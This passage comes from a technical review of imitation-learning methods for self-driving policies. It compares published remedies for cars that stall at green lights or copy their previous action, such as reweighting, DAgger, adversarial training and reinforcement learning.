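- The first trains the planner to choose a lane, taking the lane where the expert's path ends as the right answer.
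- The second moves each point of the expert's path to the nearest point on the centre of that lane, if there is one close by, and trains the planner on the result.
- The third penalises a planned path that would overlap with the predicted position of another road user.

The planner succeeded on 48.64% of the Bench2Drive routes, compared with 15.00% for VAD, the planner it was modelled on. A fairer comparison is with the same planner trained without the new losses. Adding all three losses raised its average success rate in merging and overtaking from 14.89% to 54.17%. A version trained without any imitation of the expert's path still reached 33.40%.

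None of this directly concerns a stopped car. When the expert is stationary, all the points of the recorded path have the same nearest point on the lane centre, so the corrected target also stays in one place. The planner learns to detect traffic lights, but none of the three losses connects the light to the plan. In the benchmark's traffic-sign category, the planner succeeded in 43.68% of cases. Several rivals that it beat overall did better in this category, and the best of them reached 56.43%.

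Huang and colleagues do not report stalls either, but the comfort score is indirect evidence. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that on this benchmark it mostly reflects how long a car stands still. The score fell from 46.01 for VAD to 12.37 for the new planner, so the new planner probably spent less time stationary, but we can't tell from this whether it was better at leaving traffic lights.

### Choosing by what is available

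The four methods differ most in what a developer has to supply:

| Method | What it needs | Role of the traffic light | Stalls measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-or-go stage | Labels for the expert's reasons | One of three labelled reasons | Yes |
| Causal Imitative Model | Every variable that influences speed | Left out | Yes |
| *GABRIL* | Gaze recordings of the expert | Counts if the driver looks at it | No |
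| Perception-guided training | Reliable detection of lanes and road users | Detected, but not in the three new losses | No |

Gaps in these inputs cause different errors. If a driver stops for a police officer's signal and the list of labels has no such reason, the first stage learns "go" while the second learns to brake. A missing variable in a Granger test is harder to notice, because another variable can appear to be the cause instead. With perception-guided training, anything the detector misses is also missing from the training target. Huang and colleagues show their planner hitting the open door of a parked car, which their perception system did not treat as separate from the car.

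The stop-or-go stage has the most direct evidence for helping a policy that stalls at lights. A developer whose perception system already detects traffic lights could generate rough labels automatically by marking the frames in which the car slows or waits at a red light with no other car between it and the light. Sudhakar and colleagues' results are a reason to check afterwards that the policy has not become more hesitant at green lights.

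## Making the previous action less useful to the learner

A history policy that repeats its previous action brakes late when the car is moving and stays stopped when the car is stationary. For such a policy, the inertia problem is the copycat problem at zero speed. Chuang and colleagues use the two names interchangeably. In many failures of their plain history policy, the car stopped for an obstacle and never set off again. The two problems still differ, because a single-frame policy has no past to copy but can stall by relying on its speed input.

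Three papers published between 2020 and 2022 each proposed a way to discourage a policy from copying the previous action. All three methods train offline on existing recordings, so the policy does not have to drive during training. Chuan Wen and Yang Gao co-wrote all three papers, so the comparisons below come from the people who designed the methods.

### Removing the previous action with an adversary

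The method that Wen and colleagues proposed in 2020 tries to erase the previous action from the policy's internal features. It splits the policy into an encoder $E$, which turns the observation history into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$, which computes the action from them. A third network, the adversary $D$, learns to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the features. The encoder learns to make the adversary fail:

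$$\min_{E,F}\ \max_{D}\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(e_t),a_t)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \alpha\,\ell\big(D(\mu_{e_t},a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary behaviour cloning loss. The middle term is an information bottleneck. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu_{e_t}$ and a spread, and the decoder receives a noisy sample. The term penalises the information that gets through the noise. The last term is the adversary's error, which the adversary is trained to reduce and the encoder is trained to increase. The weights $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ were 0.001 and 2.

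The adversary also receives the current action $a_t$, and the 600-frame recording of a wait at a red light helps to explain why. The previous action was the brake in 296 frames and the throttle in 304, so an adversary with no information about the frame would be right about half the time. If the adversary did not receive $a_t$, the encoder could keep it at that level only by hiding whether the driver was braking or accelerating. But the driver repeats the action in the next frame in 599 cases out of 600, so the encoder would also hide almost everything the decoder needs.

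An adversary that is given the current action can correctly predict the previous one in those 599 frames whatever the features contain, so the encoder gains nothing there by leaving out useful information. It can make the adversary wrong only in the first green frame, by leaving out the fact that the driver was braking a moment earlier, which a copying policy depends on. The drawback is that only one frame in 600 pushes the encoder to leave it out.

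Wen and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robots that received joint positions but no velocities. The table gives the average rewards for four of them:

| Task | Plain history policy | Bottleneck only | Adversary without current action | Full method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,030 | 1,629 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 473 | 322 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,260 | 795 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
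| Walker2d | 592 | 962 | 1,310 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

Giving the adversary the current action helped on three of the four tasks and made no difference on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the bottleneck alone did as well as the full method.

A further test on Hopper measured how much of the previous action remained in the features. A new network that received the plain policy's features and the current action predicted the previous action with a squared error of 0.0004. With features from adversarial training, the error was 0.0060, no better than the 0.0050 from the current action alone. Adversarial training therefore erased the previous action from the features, but it also raised the policy's error in predicting the expert's next action from 0.0009 to 0.0095. When the adversary did not receive the current action as an input, the policy's error was 0.0146.

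The observations from these robots were short lists of numbers rather than images. The 2020 paper acknowledges that the improvement on images "is not significant yet". When Wen and colleagues rebuilt the method for image-based versions of the robot tasks in 2021, it earned less reward than the plain history policy on HalfCheetah (270 against 615) and Walker2d (534 against 614), and about the same on Hopper.

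Chuang and colleagues blame the adversarial training, which they say cannot handle such a large and complex input. The encoder and the adversary keep changing each other's task, and even when the input was a short list of numbers, the designers had to set separate learning rates and, for most robots, add noise to the features. An image encoder must also learn to interpret images, which probably makes the training even harder to balance.

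### Giving more weight to the frames where copying fails

Reweighting, the 2021 method, needs no adversary. It makes copying expensive by raising the share of changepoints in the loss, since copying pays only when changepoints are rare. The procedure has four steps:

1. A small network $\psi$ learns to predict the expert's action from past actions alone, without any images.
2. For each frame, the researchers compute its squared error, $\mathrm{APE}_t = (\psi(a_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, \dots) - a_t)^2$, which they call the action prediction error.
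3. They turn the errors into weights $w_t$ that never fall as the error grows.
4. The policy trains on the weighted loss $\sum_t w_t\,(\pi(\tilde o_t) - a_t)^2$, where $\tilde o_t$ is the observation history.

For driving, the 10% of frames with the largest errors got a weight of 5, and all others got a weight of 1. Computing the weights took less than 15 minutes, and the trained policy runs exactly like an ordinary one.

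Consider ten frames around a change from red to green, with 0 for the brake and 1 for the throttle, and suppose the small network has learned to repeat the last action:

| | Frames 1–5 | Frame 6 | Frames 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Red | Green | Green |
| Expert's action | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction from past actions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared error | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A policy that copies the previous action is wrong only in frame 6. That frame has 10% of the total weight when all frames count equally, but 5/14, or 36%, in the weighted loss.

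In a long wait the effect is much smaller. The 600-frame recording has 295 red frames and only one green frame in which the previous action was the brake, and the policy reads the light with 95% accuracy. Suppose that green frame gets a weight of 5 and the other heavily weighted frames are elsewhere in the dataset. Among the frames where the previous action was the brake and the light reads as green, the misread red ones then have a total weight of 14.75 and the real green one 4.75, so braking is still the best guess. The accuracy needed to reverse this falls from 99.7% to 98.3%, which makes copying as easy to overcome as the speed rule is without weighting.

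The weights are less effective against the speed rule. A policy that relies on speed is wrong in all 5 frames in which the car pulls away, but the first is the only one that past actions fail to predict. The required accuracy therefore falls only from 98.3% to 97.0%.

A weight of 16 would make throttle the best guess even at 95% accuracy, but the policy would then also press the throttle at every red light it misread. Wen and colleagues found that a very high weight also makes the policy neglect ordinary frames, so that it sometimes failed even to stay in its lane. Small changes in the weight had little effect, with weights of 4, 5 and 6 giving success rates of 41.9%, 43.4% and 41.3%.

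Noisy labels are a further risk. If a driver's foot briefly slips off the brake at a red light, the slip is unpredictable from past actions, so it gets the same extra weight as a real departure. Wen and colleagues did not run into this problem in their experiments, but the expert in CARLA is scripted, and recordings of human drivers will contain more such errors.

### What reweighting changed in CARLA

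In NoCrash's dense traffic, reweighting raised the history policy's success rate from 33.0% to 43.4% when the policy received the car's speed, and from 25.7% to 36.8% when it did not. Both gains exceed three standard errors over three training runs. With speed, however, the reweighted policy did only about as well as a single-frame policy, which had a success rate of 42.7%. Every policy in this study, with or without reweighting, was also trained to predict the car's speed, so the gains are in addition to any benefit from speed prediction.

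The choice of frames mattered a great deal. Wen and colleagues tried three other ways of setting the weights, and all of them did worse than no weighting:

- A general statistical method for detecting changes in a series reached 28.7% with speed given.
- Extra weight for rare types of action reached 20.3%.
- Boosting, which repeatedly adds weight to the frames that the policy itself gets wrong, reached 3.0%. Its cars averaged less than 2 km/h.

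For a policy without speed as an input, reweighting nearly halved the error at changepoints in held-out recordings, from 0.076 to 0.041. Surprisingly, it also lowered the error on the other frames, from 0.014 to 0.012. Even on the training data, the reweighted policy had a lower unweighted error than the policy trained to minimise that error.

That result does not fit the argument that training prefers copying because copying has the lower loss, since ordinary training missed a policy that fitted the recordings better and drove better. Wen and colleagues suggest that the optimisation took a shortcut, settling on copying before it found the better solution. When speed was given, the error was lower at changepoints and slightly higher elsewhere, as expected.

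The evidence that reweighting got more stopped cars moving is weaker. The 2021 study reports successes and collisions but not time-outs, so the episodes with neither should be roughly those that ran out of time. When the policies were given the car's speed, these made up about 15% of episodes for the plain history policy and 14% for the reweighted one. Without speed, the shares were about 13% and 18%. By this estimate, the reweighted policy succeeded more often because it crashed less, not because it stalled less.

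The study's most direct evidence on restarting comes from a much simpler simulation, in which a car drives along a straight road with one traffic light. The plain history policy sometimes stopped at a seemingly random place and did not start again. Reweighting removed those failures, but the success rate rose only from 95.1% to 97.8% because it was already high.

### Predicting the change of action

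Reweighting makes the shortcut less useful but doesn't remove it, because the network still receives every past frame and can infer the previous action from them. Chuang and colleagues tried to prevent this through the design of the network, without an adversary.

One policy design has two streams. The memory stream takes the current frame and six past ones and learns to predict how much the expert's action changes, $r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$. The policy stream takes only the current frame as image input, combines its features with the memory stream's features $m_t$, and predicts the action.

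The reason for predicting the change comes from information theory. Ideally, the memory features would contain only what the previous action does not already reveal about the current one. The conditional mutual information $I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1})$ measures this quantity, and it has a lower bound that is easier to optimise:

$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) \;\geq\; H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t)$$

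Here $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about one quantity once another is known. Given the previous action, the current action determines the change and vice versa, so the left side equals $H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t, a_{t-1})$. Leaving $a_{t-1}$ out of the last term cannot reduce the uncertainty, which gives the bound. The bound's first term depends only on the expert, so training only has to reduce the second, which it does by predicting the change $r_t$ from the memory features $m_t$.

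Blocking the gradient between the two streams prevents the policy's errors from adjusting the memory stream, which trains only on its own tasks. Without the block, these errors would soon bring the previous action back into the memory stream's features, because that action is so useful for fitting the recordings.

In the 600-frame recording, the change is zero in every frame but one. A memory stream that always predicts "no change" therefore makes only one error, as a copying policy does, so the new target is no easier to learn from rare events. But even if the memory stream has learned nothing, the policy stream still chooses the action from the current image, whereas a copying policy keeps the car where it is.

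Part of the shortcut may remain because both streams also predict the car's speed, which is easy for the memory stream with seven frames. The policy stream then receives features that reveal whether the car is standing still, and it could still learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is not guaranteed to remove all information about the previous action.

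### Which parts of the design matter

Chuang and colleagues tested the design in dense traffic under familiar conditions, with the speed input withheld, and then changed one part at a time:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full design | 52.0% |
| Predicted change added to the previous action, no policy stream | 0.0% |
| Controls computed from memory features alone | 0.0% |
| Memory stream predicts the current action | 41.3% |
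| Memory stream predicts the previous action | 47.0% |
| No blocked gradient | 45.0% |

The two versions without a policy stream failed in every episode, so the memory features alone do not contain enough information to drive. Predicting the change from the last two actions instead of one barely changed the result, at 52.6%, and using the last four lowered it slightly to 50.7%.

The fifth row doesn't fit the theory well. A memory stream that learns to predict the previous action should encode the information that the design is meant to exclude. Yet this version reached 47.0%, well above the plain history policy's 34.1%, and with only three training runs, the 5-point gap between it and the full design could be chance.

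Some of the improvement may therefore come from the layout, in which one stream sees only the current frame and cannot change the other. Chuang and colleagues tested whether a larger network explains the gain by also giving a plain history policy two streams. Its success rate fell to 23.7%. But both of its streams saw the past frames, so this comparison does not measure the value of a stream without them.

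There is better evidence that the full design copies the previous action less. In the repeated-frame test, it wrongly switched to stopping less than half as often as the plain history policy. A separate network also predicted the previous action less accurately from the full design's features, with a squared error of 0.075, compared with 0.048 for the plain policy and 0.050 for the reweighted one.

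Chuang and colleagues also report the percentage of cases in which each policy passed a junction "while the traffic light is green". It was 30.6% for the plain history policy, 42.1% with reweighting and 66.3% with the new design. This percentage could mean the share of green lights at which the car drove on, in which case the increase would be strong evidence of reduced inertia. It could also mean the share of all crossings that happened on green, in which case the increase would mainly show that the policy ran fewer red lights.

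### The methods side by side

The table combines the two studies. All figures are percentages of episodes in dense traffic. "Expert queries" is an online method in which the policy drives and the scripted expert labels the situations the policy reaches. The expert labeled 120,000 situations in the 2021 study and 150,000 in the 2022 study. Random history dropout used a rate of one half.

| Method | Success, 2021, with speed | Success, 2021, without speed | Success, 2022, without speed | Collisions, 2022 | Time-outs, 2022 |
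|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame policy | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 | 76.4 | 11.1 |
| Plain history policy | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Random history dropout | 34.0 | 25.3 | 35.6 | 45.3 | 20.3 |
| Adversarial removal | 35.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 | 34.4 | 35.3 |
| Reweighting | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 | 33.9 | 24.8 |
| Predicting the change | – | – | 52.0 | 25.0 | 23.3 |
| Expert queries | 35.2 | 28.3 | 42.7 | 35.0 | 23.0 |

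The methods' ranking by success is fairly stable across comparisons. Reweighting beat the plain history policy in all three, and adversarial removal never differed much from the plain history policy. Predicting the change in action did best in the only study that included it, about 2.6 standard errors ahead of reweighting.

The types of failure are much less stable across the two studies. In the 2021 study, the plain history policy without speed as an input collided in about 61% of episodes. In the 2022 study, a very similar policy collided in only 30% and mostly failed by running out of time. Reweighting therefore seemed to prevent collisions in the first study and time-outs in the second. The studies used different batch sizes and learning rates, which may be enough to change whether a policy tends to collide or run out of time. Only the 2022 figures support the claim that reweighting cures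 inertia.

Even there, the methods are hard to tell apart by how often cars got stuck. Among episodes without a collision, the plain history policy ran out of time in 51% and adversarial removal in 53%. The share was 37% for reweighting, 36% for random dropout, 35% for expert queries and 31% for predicting the change. Dropout had a poor success rate because collisions rose by half.

The advantage of predicting the change carries over to other conditions. In dense traffic in a new town, success rose from 15.3% to 25.7%, compared with 16.3% for reweighting, and time-outs fell from 52.0% to 30.7%. Collisions rose from 43.3% to 50.3%, perhaps because cars that no longer stall meet more traffic. In new weather, the success figure in dense traffic rose from 6.0 to 19.0. These figures are probably counts out of 50 episodes, not percentages, because successes, collisions and time-outs add up to about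 50 for most methods.

Expert queries add situations that the recordings lack, which is why Chuang and colleagues call them an "oracle" method. Surprisingly, two offline methods matched or beat them. However, the queries covered only 150,000 frames, or about four hours of driving at ten frames a second, compared with 100 hours in the dataset.

The most important limit for a developer is that the 2022 study withheld the speed input from every policy, so it did not test whether predicting the change would help a history policy that receives its speed. A single-frame policy with a speed input has no previous action to copy, so the adversary and the memory stream have nothing to remove. Reweighting could still help such a policy because it gives extra weight to the moment of departure regardless of the inputs, but the 2021 study applied it only to history policies.

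### An easier shortcut

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022), by some of the same researchers, takes the opposite approach and offers the network a better shortcut. A small network first makes a rough estimate of the action from the current frame alone, and the history policy receives this estimate as an extra input. The policy can still use the past frames in cases such as a pedestrian who has just disappeared behind a parked car.

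The method relies on a tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions of their inputs. The researchers illustrate this with two curves, $1.5x^5 + 2x$ and $1.5x^4 + 2x$, which are close together between 0 and 1 and far apart between 1 and 2. They trained a network on points from the first curve between 0 and 1, then measured its error on that curve between 1 and 2. The error was 0.24 when the network received $x^5$ as an extra input. When it received $x^4$ instead, it followed the second curve and the error was 9.1. With no extra input, the error was 18.1.

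They report that the method beat several established alternatives in CARLA. Whether it helps with a stopped car, however, depends on the small network's rough estimate. If the current observation includes the speed, that network can learn the false rule that a stopped car stays stopped, and the history policy would then receive an estimate based on that rule.

### Relatives in recent planners

Recent planners have adopted ideas close to these methods, but their tests say little about restarting. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ResAD*, describe a planner that predicts changes of motion. It extends the car's current velocity in a straight line and learns only the difference between that line and the recorded path:

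$$r(t) = p_{\text{recorded}}(t) - \big(p_0 + v_0\,t\big)$$

The researchers argue that the new target makes the planner learn why a path must change instead of relying on spurious correlations. They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. NAVSIM simulates each planned path for a few seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements, and it combines safety, progress and comfort into a score from 0 to 100. The new target raised the score from 85.1 to 86.3, and adding it to TransFuser raised that planner's score from 84.0 to 85.2.

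The formula has no effect when the car is stopped at a traffic light. When $v_0$ is zero, the straight line shrinks to the car's current position, and the difference is the recorded path itself. The planner is therefore trained on the same target as before, with the same long waits and rare departures. ResAD also adds random noise to the velocity in training, which gives a stopped car a slightly different straight line each time, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how this affects departures.

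*CARE-Drive* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar kind of reweighting to a planner built on a vision-language model. After each pass through the data, it scores the planner's path for every training scene and doubles the weight of scenes where that path scores more than one point below the recorded one. On NAVSIM, this raised the score from 85.9 to 86.5. The comparison used only one training run with reweighting and one without, and the paper's 95% interval for a slightly larger difference, 0.8 points between its planner and a rival, includes zero.

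This rule could suit departures better than weights based on past actions. A planner that stays put when the driver pulls away makes too little progress, so the whole departure should gain weight, not just its first frame. In the 600-frame example, doubling the weight of all 5 departure frames would lower the accuracy needed to overcome the speed rule from 98.3% to 96.7%, slightly lower than a weight of 5 on the first frame would. But the rule resembles boosting, which also weights frames by the policy's own errors and performed so badly in 2021, although doubling the weight once is a much gentler change.

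Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, criticise earlier tests of such remedies for using the original recordings. Future actions in those recordings depend heavily on past ones, so a planner that merely extrapolates can do well. Their benchmark takes one second of recorded driving from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of real drives, and gives the planner several alternative goals, such as turning left where the driver went straight. A planner that only continues its past motion will miss most of those goals.

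The benchmark tests copying in the choice of direction more than in the decision to start moving, because Zhou and colleagues place every alternative goal at the same distance from the start as the original one. If the recorded driver waited at a light throughout, all the goals are close to the stopped car, and the benchmark would not reveal a planner that never moves.

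## Letting the policy drive during training

The remedies described so far use recordings in which the car almost never stands still at a green light. A policy that drives during training produces these missing frames whenever it stalls. If an expert labels those frames with pressing the throttle, the rule that a stopped car stays stopped no longer fits the data.

Few such frames are needed. In the 600-frame example, where the policy reads the light correctly 95% of the time, 14.75 of the stopped frames with a green reading are misread red lights and only 4.75 are real green ones. Suppose the policy stalls at green for $n$ frames and the expert labels each of them with the throttle. Throttle becomes the best guess once

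$$0.95\,(5+n) > 14.75, \quad \text{that is, when } n \ge 11.$$

At ten frames a second, this is just over a second of standing still. If the expert also labels 295 red frames from the wait before the stall, the number of frames needed rises to 27. Without those red frames, a history policy that copies its previous action needs 15, because the original recording has only one frame in which throttle follows brake.

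### DAgger

Ross and colleagues, who also proved the quadratic error bound for cloning, turned this idea into a training method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive and store what it observes.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each stored situation.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

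In the basic version, the policy controls the car whatever the expert answers, so a stall lasts long enough to yield plenty of frames.

Merging the data from all rounds matters because a corrected policy stops stalling, so later rounds contain few examples of how to recover from a stall. Suppose the first round adds a red wait of 295 frames and a stall of 300 frames at green. Throttle is then correct in 91% of the stopped frames with a green reading, and the car restarts. Each later round adds an ordinary stop, with 295 red frames and 5 green ones. A policy trained only on the newest round would soon stall again. With merged data, the policy would keep restarting for 26 such rounds before braking became the best guess again, and the next stall would then add new examples of the correction. This dilution may be one reason expert queries brought only modest gains in CARLA.

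With interaction, as Spencer and colleagues restate the result, the bound grows only linearly with the number of steps $T$:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\epsilon.$$

Here $J$ is the total cost of a drive, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert. The factor $u$ is the most one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. It equals 1 if the cost counts disagreements with the expert.

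The error rate $\epsilon$ is now measured in situations the policy itself reaches, which makes a small value harder to achieve. The speed rule is wrong in only 5 of the 600 recorded frames. If it drives the same minute itself, starting from the wait at the red light, it never moves and is wrong in all 305 green frames. DAgger has to find a policy that does well on both the recorded data and the data gathered while the policy drives.

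The expert's labels help only if the policy can see what they depend on. If the traffic light is outside the camera's view, no policy can match the labels at both red and green. Suppose that in one round the car waits 295 frames at red and then stalls for a full minute at green. The data would then contain 605 stopped frames at green and 590 at red. Because green frames outnumber red ones, throttle would be the best guess whatever the light's colour, and the car would drive through red lights.

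### Who gives the labels

Human drivers find this kind of labelling hard because they have to supply steering and pedal positions quickly for a car that does not respond to them, so they lack the feedback they normally use to correct themselves. Spencer and colleagues therefore consider querying an expert impractical in many settings. De Haan and colleagues add that it may be impossible to put a person into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy reaches.

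A stall is an easier case because the main question is whether the car should go, which someone could answer later from a video. But collecting stalls on public roads would still mean blocking traffic at green lights.

In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) instead use a scripted expert in CARLA. They start from SimLingo, a camera-based planner built around a vision-language model. In one set of drives, the expert takes over after a collision, a lane departure or a missed red light or stop sign. In another, it takes over shortly before a collision that braking alone would no longer prevent. In both sets, it also takes over to restart the car when it has made too little progress for a long time. From these takeovers, the researchers keep only the frames that follow the restart.

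That choice discards the stall itself. In the 600-frame example, the expert needs 5 frames to get the car moving, so collecting the 11 frames that change the best guess would take three restarts. A fixed test of progress is still a sensible trigger for calling the expert. Some other versions of DAgger call the expert when several policies choose different actions, but policies trained on the same recordings would probably all keep a stopped car stopped.

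Zhong and colleagues also let the expert plan only around road users within the student's field of view. This made the expert drive worse, succeeding on 82% of the Bench2Drive routes compared with 92% for the scripted expert they started from. The restriction still seems to have helped the student, whose success rate was 2.9 points lower without it, but the comparison used only one trained policy per version.

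With the full method, the planner succeeded on 73% of the routes, up from 67% for the published SimLingo. On routes about ten times as long, its driving score rose from 22 to 45 and its route completion from 70% to 83%. Most of the improvement on the short routes probably has little to do with restarting, because collisions accounted for 53 of the 68 failures the researchers analysed in the original planner, and stalls for at most 15.

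### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues use interaction more sparingly. They first train one network to drive with any subset of its inputs, then use a few queries to choose the subset. A mask $G$ contains a one for each visible input and a zero for each hidden one. For every training example, the method draws a random mask and gives the network both the masked observation and the mask itself:

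$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big)$$

Here $X$ is the observation and $f_\phi$ the network. Training resembles dropout, but a policy trained with ordinary dropout sees every input when it drives, whereas this one drives with the mask that the search selects. The search with an expert has five steps:

1. Let the network drive several episodes, each with a random mask, and store the situations it reaches.
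2. Pick the situations in which different masks lead to the most different actions.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in those situations only.
4. Draw masks, measure their errors on the expert's answers, and fit a weight for each input. Masks that keep the useful inputs become more likely in later draws.
5. Return the most likely mask.

If no expert is available, the policy drives an episode with each sampled mask, and the total reward replaces the expert's answers.

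On MountainCar and Hopper, the expert version earned more reward than DAgger with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards, while the expert version used only 20 in one MountainCar test. But the expert version closed only part of the gap to a policy that had never seen the misleading input, and it did not work on the Atari games. The reward version closed most of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper after tens of episodes, and all of it on Pong and UpNDown.

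The method cannot try every mask, because $n$ inputs give $2^n$ of them. That is about $10^9$ masks for the 30 numbers that describe a Pong image and about $10^{15}$ for the 50 that describe an UpNDown image. The method therefore assumes that each input adds its own fixed amount to a mask's score. This assumption fits driving poorly, because a policy needs both the car's speed and the distance to a stationary lorry to determine how hard to brake.

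The method also needs each input to describe a separate factor. When de Haan and colleagues used a random rotation to mix MountainCar's three inputs, the reward after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165. A camera image would first need to be compressed into separate factors, as the Atari images were. The researchers did not test the method on driving.

Even a perfect search would not give a stalling policy the right rule, because speed is one of the expert's true reasons. The policy in the 600-frame example has two inputs and therefore four masks. The table gives the number of wrong frames for each, on the recording and in a minute when the car waits at red for 295 frames and then stalls at green for 305:

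| Inputs kept | Best rule from the recording | Wrong on recording | Wrong in stalled minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and light | Brake when stopped | 5 | 305 |
| Speed | Brake when stopped | 5 | 305 |
| Light | Throttle on green | 30 | 30 |
| None | Always throttle | 295 | 295 |

The expert's answers about the minute when the car was stalled would favour a policy that uses only the light. The search would therefore remove speed from the policy's inputs, which would get the car moving but leave the policy unable to judge how hard to brake. DAgger keeps both inputs and learns a new way to combine them.

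### Using a simulator without new labels

Spencer and colleagues propose a method for developers who have recordings and a simulator but cannot keep querying the expert. It is meant for their Goldilocks regime, which includes the case of a stalled single-frame policy. In the hard regime, where the policy reaches situations the expert never visited, only further queries to the expert can guarantee linear error.

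For the Goldilocks regime, they prove that plain cloning costs at most

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min\big(TCu\epsilon,\; T^2\epsilon\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error on the recordings and $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy and the expert visit a situation. In the stalled minute, the policy stands at green in 305 frames and the expert in 5, so $C = 61$. With $u = 1$, the first term is $600 \times 61 \times \tfrac{5}{600} = 305$, exactly the number of mistakes that the speed rule makes. The second is 3,000, more than the number of frames.

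The method is called ALICE, for Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts. It runs the current policy in the simulator, compares the situations it reaches with the recorded ones, computes a new loss on the recordings, and retrains on the losses from all rounds so far. In its simplest form, the loss gives each recorded situation $s$ a weight

$$w(s) = \frac{\rho_{\hat\pi}(s)}{\rho_{\pi^*}(s)},$$

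where $\rho$ is the frequency of the situation under the policy or the expert. This removes $C$ from the bound, which becomes $Tu(\epsilon+\gamma)$. Here $\epsilon$ is the weighted error and $\gamma$ the error in estimating the ratio.

Weights based on the policy's reading of the light cannot distinguish real green lights from red ones misread as green. A simulator also provides the true colour, and if the recordings had colour labels, the developer could base the weights on the true colour instead. Each of the 5 frames of pulling away would then count 61 times, and each red frame once. Throttle would have 95% of the weight among the stopped frames with a green reading, and the car would restart.

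Another form of the loss compares where the policy and the expert end up one step later. An opposing network is trained to tell the two apart by any feature that differs, which for a stalled car would include speed. The guarantee assumes that the policy can always return to the expert's situations in one step. A car that has stood at a green light for ten seconds cannot catch up in one step of a tenth of a second, so the guarantee does not cover it.

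ALICE has little experimental support, because plain cloning left almost nothing to improve on the benchmarks that Spencer and colleagues examined.

### Rewarding progress

Reinforcement learning can replace the expert's labels with a reward, a number that reflects the result of an action. The policy tries actions in a simulator, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The designer can then penalise standing still directly, but the penalty works only if the stalled policy sometimes applies the throttle. A cloned policy that sampled its actions in the recorded proportions would do so in 24% of the stopped frames with a green reading, so it is a workable starting point.

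Zhou and colleagues combine imitation and reinforcement learning to counter the copycat problem. A motion-prediction network trained by imitation describes the scene, and a smaller network learns by reinforcement to set the acceleration and turning rate. Every tenth of a second, the progress reward is the distance gained towards the goal minus 0.1 metres, so a stationary car loses 1 point per second. The car also loses 1 point for each step in which it touches another vehicle, the same as for a second of standing still, and it earns 10 for reaching the goal. None of the five reward terms concerns traffic lights, so the car is penalised as much for waiting at a red light as for stalling at a green one.

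The results show what such a reward can buy. All figures are percentages of scenes:

| Goals | Training | Reached goal | Collided | Left road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Imitation | 51.0 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 32.7 |
| Original | Reinforcement | 4.4 | 33.9 | 56.0 | 5.7 |
| Original | Both | 58.0 | 27.3 | 14.2 | 0.5 |
| Alternative | Imitation | 30.8 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 44.7 |
| Alternative | Reinforcement | 4.1 | 32.8 | 56.3 | 6.8 |
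| Alternative | Both | 49.6 | 22.3 | 26.8 | 1.3 |

With the original goals, the share of stuck cars fell by 32.2 points, but successes rose by only 7.0 points, while collisions rose by 15.1 and departures from the road by 10.1. With the alternative goals, the share of stuck cars fell by 43.4 points and successes rose by 18.8, a larger fraction of the drop.

"Stuck" counts every car that neither reached the goal, collided, nor left the road, so it probably includes some that were merely slow or missed the goal. Zhou and colleagues also removed the test scenes in which the recorded car stood still. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a policy pulls away from a traffic light.

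Changing the reward weights did not control the trade-off between collisions and stuck cars as expected. With the alternative goals, making the weight of progress ten times larger hardly changed the results. Making the penalties for collisions and leaving the road five times larger raised collisions from 23.0% to 27.3% and reduced stuck cars from 1.6% to 0.1%.

### Training in reconstructed streets

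In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved reinforcement learning from game-like simulators to reconstructions of real streets. They used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can render from new viewpoints. They first trained a planner on 2,000 hours of human driving. They then let it drive in 3,968 reconstructed scenes of dense traffic, with four training steps of reinforcement learning for every step of imitation learning.

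The planner collided in 8.9% of 337 unseen scenes, compared with 27.0% for the best of three rival planners trained by imitation. The same planner collided in 22.9% of scenes when the final training stage used only imitation and in 14.3% when it used only reinforcement learning.

The reward contains no term for progress. It penalises collisions and deviations from the human driver's path, but it measures deviation from the nearest point on that path, so a car standing still on the path incurs no deviation penalty. The policy learns when to accelerate or brake only from collisions with moving objects. Other vehicles create some indirect pressure to move, because they replay their recorded movements and will hit a stalled car from behind. After such a collision, an extra loss term makes acceleration more likely. A stalled car with nobody behind it gets no correction, and none of the nine reported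 measures would reveal it.

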